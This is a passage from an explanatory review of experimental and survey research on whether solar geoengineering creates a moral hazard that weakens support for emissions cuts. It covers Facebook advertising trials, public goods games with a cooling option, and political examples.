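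Other researchers have asked about taxes, which are closer to national policy. Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, found that a brief introduction to solar geoengineering had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy in a nationally representative sample in Britain. In the United States, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*, found that people who received information about solar geoengineering were more likely to support a national carbon tax. However, people don't have to pay a tax they support in a survey, and some supporters might vote differently once they knew how much they would have to pay.

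*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) argues that earlier results conflict partly because the studies used different methods. In some studies, participants could tell that the research was about climate change and might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo gave 2,284 Americans three short texts to hide the study's purpose. Everyone read about abortion and gene editing, and the third text covered either solar geoengineering, ordinary emissions cuts or racism. Participants earned a few pence by answering questions about the texts and could donate the money to a climate charity. The researchers also recorded who clicked on links to climate petitions, who supported a carbon tax and who intended to reduce their own emissions.

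Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect in the study. Equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect above a chosen size, indicated no meaningfully large effect.

A small effect could still matter in politics. The researchers planned a sample large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect that explained about 1 per cent of the variation in people's responses. That is very small by convention, but in a yes-or-no vote with opinion evenly split, it would mean a gap of about 10 percentage points between people who had read about cooling and people who hadn't. A study of this size could easily miss a shift of two or three points, which would be enough to decide a close referendum.

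### What people hear about it

Some researchers have found evidence of moral hazard. According to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues reported in 2019 that reading about geoengineering reduced Americans' support for emissions cuts, although the size and significance of the effect depended on how the text described the technology.

An earlier dispute was also about wording. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group led by Dan Kahan of Yale University, found no support for moral hazard in an experiment in the United States and Britain. It also reported that information about geoengineering could reduce political disagreement over climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization*, disputed the second conclusion, arguing that the text participants read had misinformed them.

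Most of the texts in these experiments were short, and several were deliberately balanced. A lobbying campaign would probably be long and one-sided. People who heard for years that cooling was cheap and safe might react differently from people who had just read a paragraph listing its risks.

*Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) tested a wider range of messages in a more natural setting. In three experiments in 2018 and 2019, about 340,000 Facebook users saw advertisements from a large American environmental group. The researchers counted how many "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

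In the first experiment, the advertisements named either clean technology or solar geoengineering, asked whether it could help address climate change, and invited users to support "sensible" or "rational" policy. The number of likes didn't differ significantly between the two technologies. The exception was an angry advertisement that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse". Among users interested in the environment, it drew more likes from conservatives and fewer from liberals than a version that attacked oil companies without mentioning geoengineering. This was mainly because the version without geoengineering was popular with liberals but not with conservatives.

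The second experiment measured newsletter sign-ups among about 91,000 people interested in the environment. Some advertisements warned against letting solar geoengineering or carbon removal distract from emissions cuts. Others said these methods could limit climate change without cuts.

| Message | Liberals who signed up | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
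| Solar geoengineering is a distraction | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering avoids the need for cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |
| Carbon removal is a distraction | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Carbon removal avoids the need for cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Sign-ups fell sharply among liberals and moderates, but not significantly among conservatives. Merk and Wagner call this crowding out, although they conclude overall that the messages had little effect.

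The fall in sign-ups is hard to interpret. People who responded to the last kind of message were offering to support work on solar geoengineering or carbon removal, not on emissions cuts. If many people were looking for an excuse to avoid cuts, that message should have drawn more sign-ups than the plain advertisement, but it drew fewer. The plain advertisement was also shorter, so some users may have stopped reading the others.

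When the researchers asked for likes instead of sign-ups, the fall mostly disappeared for solar geoengineering. Among moderates, the "distraction" message raised the share who liked the page from 2.55 to 3.56 per cent. Liking a page and signing up both take seconds, so the experiments are better evidence of what attracts attention on Facebook than of how people would vote on a carbon tax.

### Games with a choice between cutting and cooling

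Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, used a game in which 120 American students had to worry about what other participants might do, unlike people in the studies of individuals. The students played 15 rounds in groups of three that changed every round. In each round, a student received 100 tokens and could keep them or invest them in protecting the whole group from damage. Investing represented cutting emissions.

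Sixty-three students played only this game. The other 57 played it for five rounds and then gained a second option. After seeing how much the group had invested, they could use free but imperfect cooling to reduce the remaining damage. The largest amount of cooling any player chose applied to all three players, and each did best at a different amount.

| Average investment per player | No cooling option | Cooling option from round 6 |
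|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 to 5 | 47.7 | 48.1 |
| Rounds 6 to 15 | 32.6 | 41.0 |

Investment fell in both versions, as it usually does in games of this kind. The cooling option made the fall smaller but did not raise investment above its starting level. Groups with the option used about 25 per cent more cooling than was best for the group, usually because of the player who wanted the most. Investment may have fallen less with the option because players who feared too much cooling could reduce the need for it by investing more beforehand.

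The cooling always worked in that game, but it could fail in the one reported in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023). In this experiment, 104 people played in groups of four, with 200 tokens per group. Each token contributed protected 1 per cent of everyone's remaining tokens, so 100 gave full protection. If a group contributed less than 100, any member could use the cooling for free. If it worked, everyone kept all their remaining tokens, and if it failed, everyone lost them all. Players knew the odds before they decided how much to contribute.

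| Chance that cooling works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who used cooling when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooling option | 77.9 | 8% | n/a |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% | 7% |

When the cooling had at most a 50 per cent chance of working, groups contributed significantly more than they did without it. They had good reason to fear that someone would use it. If each of the four players independently had a 15 per cent chance of using it, the chance that at least one would was almost 50 per cent. Even when the cooling had only a 10 per cent chance of working, somebody could be expected to try it in about a quarter of the groups that fell short.

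When the cooling was 90 per cent reliable, average contributions were 16 per cent lower than without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is based on only 36 group results, so it could still reflect a real fall.

Contributing less would also have made sense. A group that contributed nothing and used the reliable cooling would keep an average of 180 tokens, while one that contributed enough for full protection would keep 100. Players reduced their contributions, but by much less than was in their financial interest. Still, people who thought SAI was nearly safe would have much the same incentive as these players, and they might well cut emissions less than people who feared it.

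### Players who expected others to slacken

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) let one player decide whether to use geoengineering for the rest of the group. Their book *Climate Games* (2024) describes the rules. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth one cent each, and a disaster would take all their tokens unless they contributed a total of 160. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could use geoengineering at no cost, which would either prevent the disaster completely or do nothing.

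The policymaker knew the chance of success, between 10 and 90 per cent. The citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, and they contributed about the same amount either way. That was sensible, because splitting the 160 tokens equally would let each keep 60 for certain, while relying on geoengineering, with an average chance of success of 50 per cent, would let each keep an average of 50.

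The policymakers behaved differently. When geoengineering had a 90 per cent chance of working, 99 per cent of them used it, but at a 10 per cent chance only 39 per cent did. Andrews and colleagues conclude that policymakers expected citizens who thought geoengineering would save them to contribute less. That hardly mattered if geoengineering was likely to work, but if it was likely to fail, the group would need the citizens' money. Some policymakers may instead have seen little point in using something that would probably fail, even though it was free.

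In a second experiment, the researchers hid the possible odds from half of the citizens to test whether not knowing them made people too optimistic. Some groups also played without any mention of geoengineering. Citizens contributed about 50 tokens in every version. They gave slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the researchers consider the difference too small to mean much.

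The policymakers in the game were people recruited online, whereas real officials have advisers, opinion polls and elections to consider. But the Cultural Cognition Project reports that fear of moral hazard has already affected a real project. Scientists at Cambridge University had to postpone a simple test involving a hose attached to a helium balloon after political resistance based on the moral hazard argument. A mistaken fear of moral hazard could therefore hold back research even if the public would not have eased off on cutting emissions.

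### Why surveys and games can differ

Many surveys find that reading about SAI has little effect, while some games find that players contribute substantially more when cooling is an option. These results do not contradict each other. Someone who reads about SAI has almost no influence over whether anybody will use it, so the reaction depends mostly on how that person feels about climate change and technology. In a group of three or four, each player's contribution makes a real difference to whether the others will want cooling, so a player who fears it has a practical reason to contribute more.

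Players in the games also know exactly how dangerous the cooling is. The games can show that people contribute more when cooling is risky and perhaps less when it is reliable, but not whether voters or governments would believe it is risky or reliable. Surveys measure people's real beliefs about SAI but leave out the threat from other countries.

The governments of the largest emitters are most like the players in the experiments, because their emissions cuts could noticeably change how much cooling others want. A small country is more like a survey participant, because its cuts would barely affect a free driver's decision.

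None of these games reproduces one of the strongest temptations for a government, which is to do too little and leave the consequences to its successors. Players who contributed too little could lose money within the hour. The games may therefore make moral hazard look weaker than it would be in national politics.

### Governments, companies and lobbyists

Companies that profit from fossil fuels have a stronger motive than most voters to promote solar geoengineering as an alternative to emissions cuts. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, a short essay on Gernot Wagner's website, predicts that vested interests "will surely exploit" the technology as another reason to do too little.

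At least one prominent politician has already used geoengineering as an argument against emissions cuts. In June 2008, while the US Senate was debating a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions, Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House of Representatives, urged readers of the magazine *Human Events* to oppose it and presented geoengineering as a much cheaper way to deal with global warming. The bill failed, but this isn't evidence that his argument changed the result. The bill had many opponents who were worried about its cost, and Gingrich would probably have opposed it even if nobody had thought of geoengineering.

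Cooling credits could have a similar effect on companies. A firm that bought them from Make Sunsets might feel it had dealt with its emissions without reducing any. Researchers could not tell from sales figures alone whether this had happened, because some buyers might have done nothing without the credits and others might buy them on top of their own cuts.

Carbon removal offers a partial comparison, because governments already rely on it in their plans. Andrews and colleagues note that every path the UN's climate science panel describes for avoiding catastrophic climate change includes some removal. Peeters (2025), in *Doubling down on emissions reductions*, argues that relying on carbon removal, adaptation or solar geoengineering deters emissions cuts. Peeters makes this argument on ethical grounds and does not measure how much any government has eased its efforts. Experiments on whether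 carbon removal deters emissions cuts have had mixed results, as have those on solar geoengineering.

Carbon removal is only partly comparable to solar geoengineering because a government setting a target can subtract tonnes of removed carbon from its emissions, but not degrees of cooling. This makes removal easier to use, on paper, as an excuse for weaker cuts, although cooling might be more tempting politically because it is faster and cheaper.

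Surveys of experts give a little evidence about people closer to policy. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which ordinary people showed signs of moral hazard but experts on climate engineering did not. In another 2019 survey, climate experts who expected worse damage from climate change were less inclined to support solar geoengineering, unless they expected the damage in their own country. Governments might likewise become less cautious once their own voters were harmed. But experts do not face elections or pressure from industry, and their survey answers are not binding.

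The experiments described here took place in Germany, Britain and the United States, so they provide little evidence about public opinion in the hot countries with the most to gain from cooling. Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering* describes an international survey in which people in the global South worried more about moral hazard than people in richer countries, but still supported developing the technologies. Their governments might therefore win public support for a cooling programme even if many voters expected it to weaken emissions cuts.

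Even a real programme might not show whether solar geoengineering reduces emissions cuts because, as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out, nobody could observe the same world without it for comparison. People once had similar worries about adaptation, such as building flood defences, and researchers still can't tell whether growing attention to it has reduced emissions cuts. If a government weakened its emissions target after a cooling programme began, the cause might instead be a recession, an election or a rise in energy prices.
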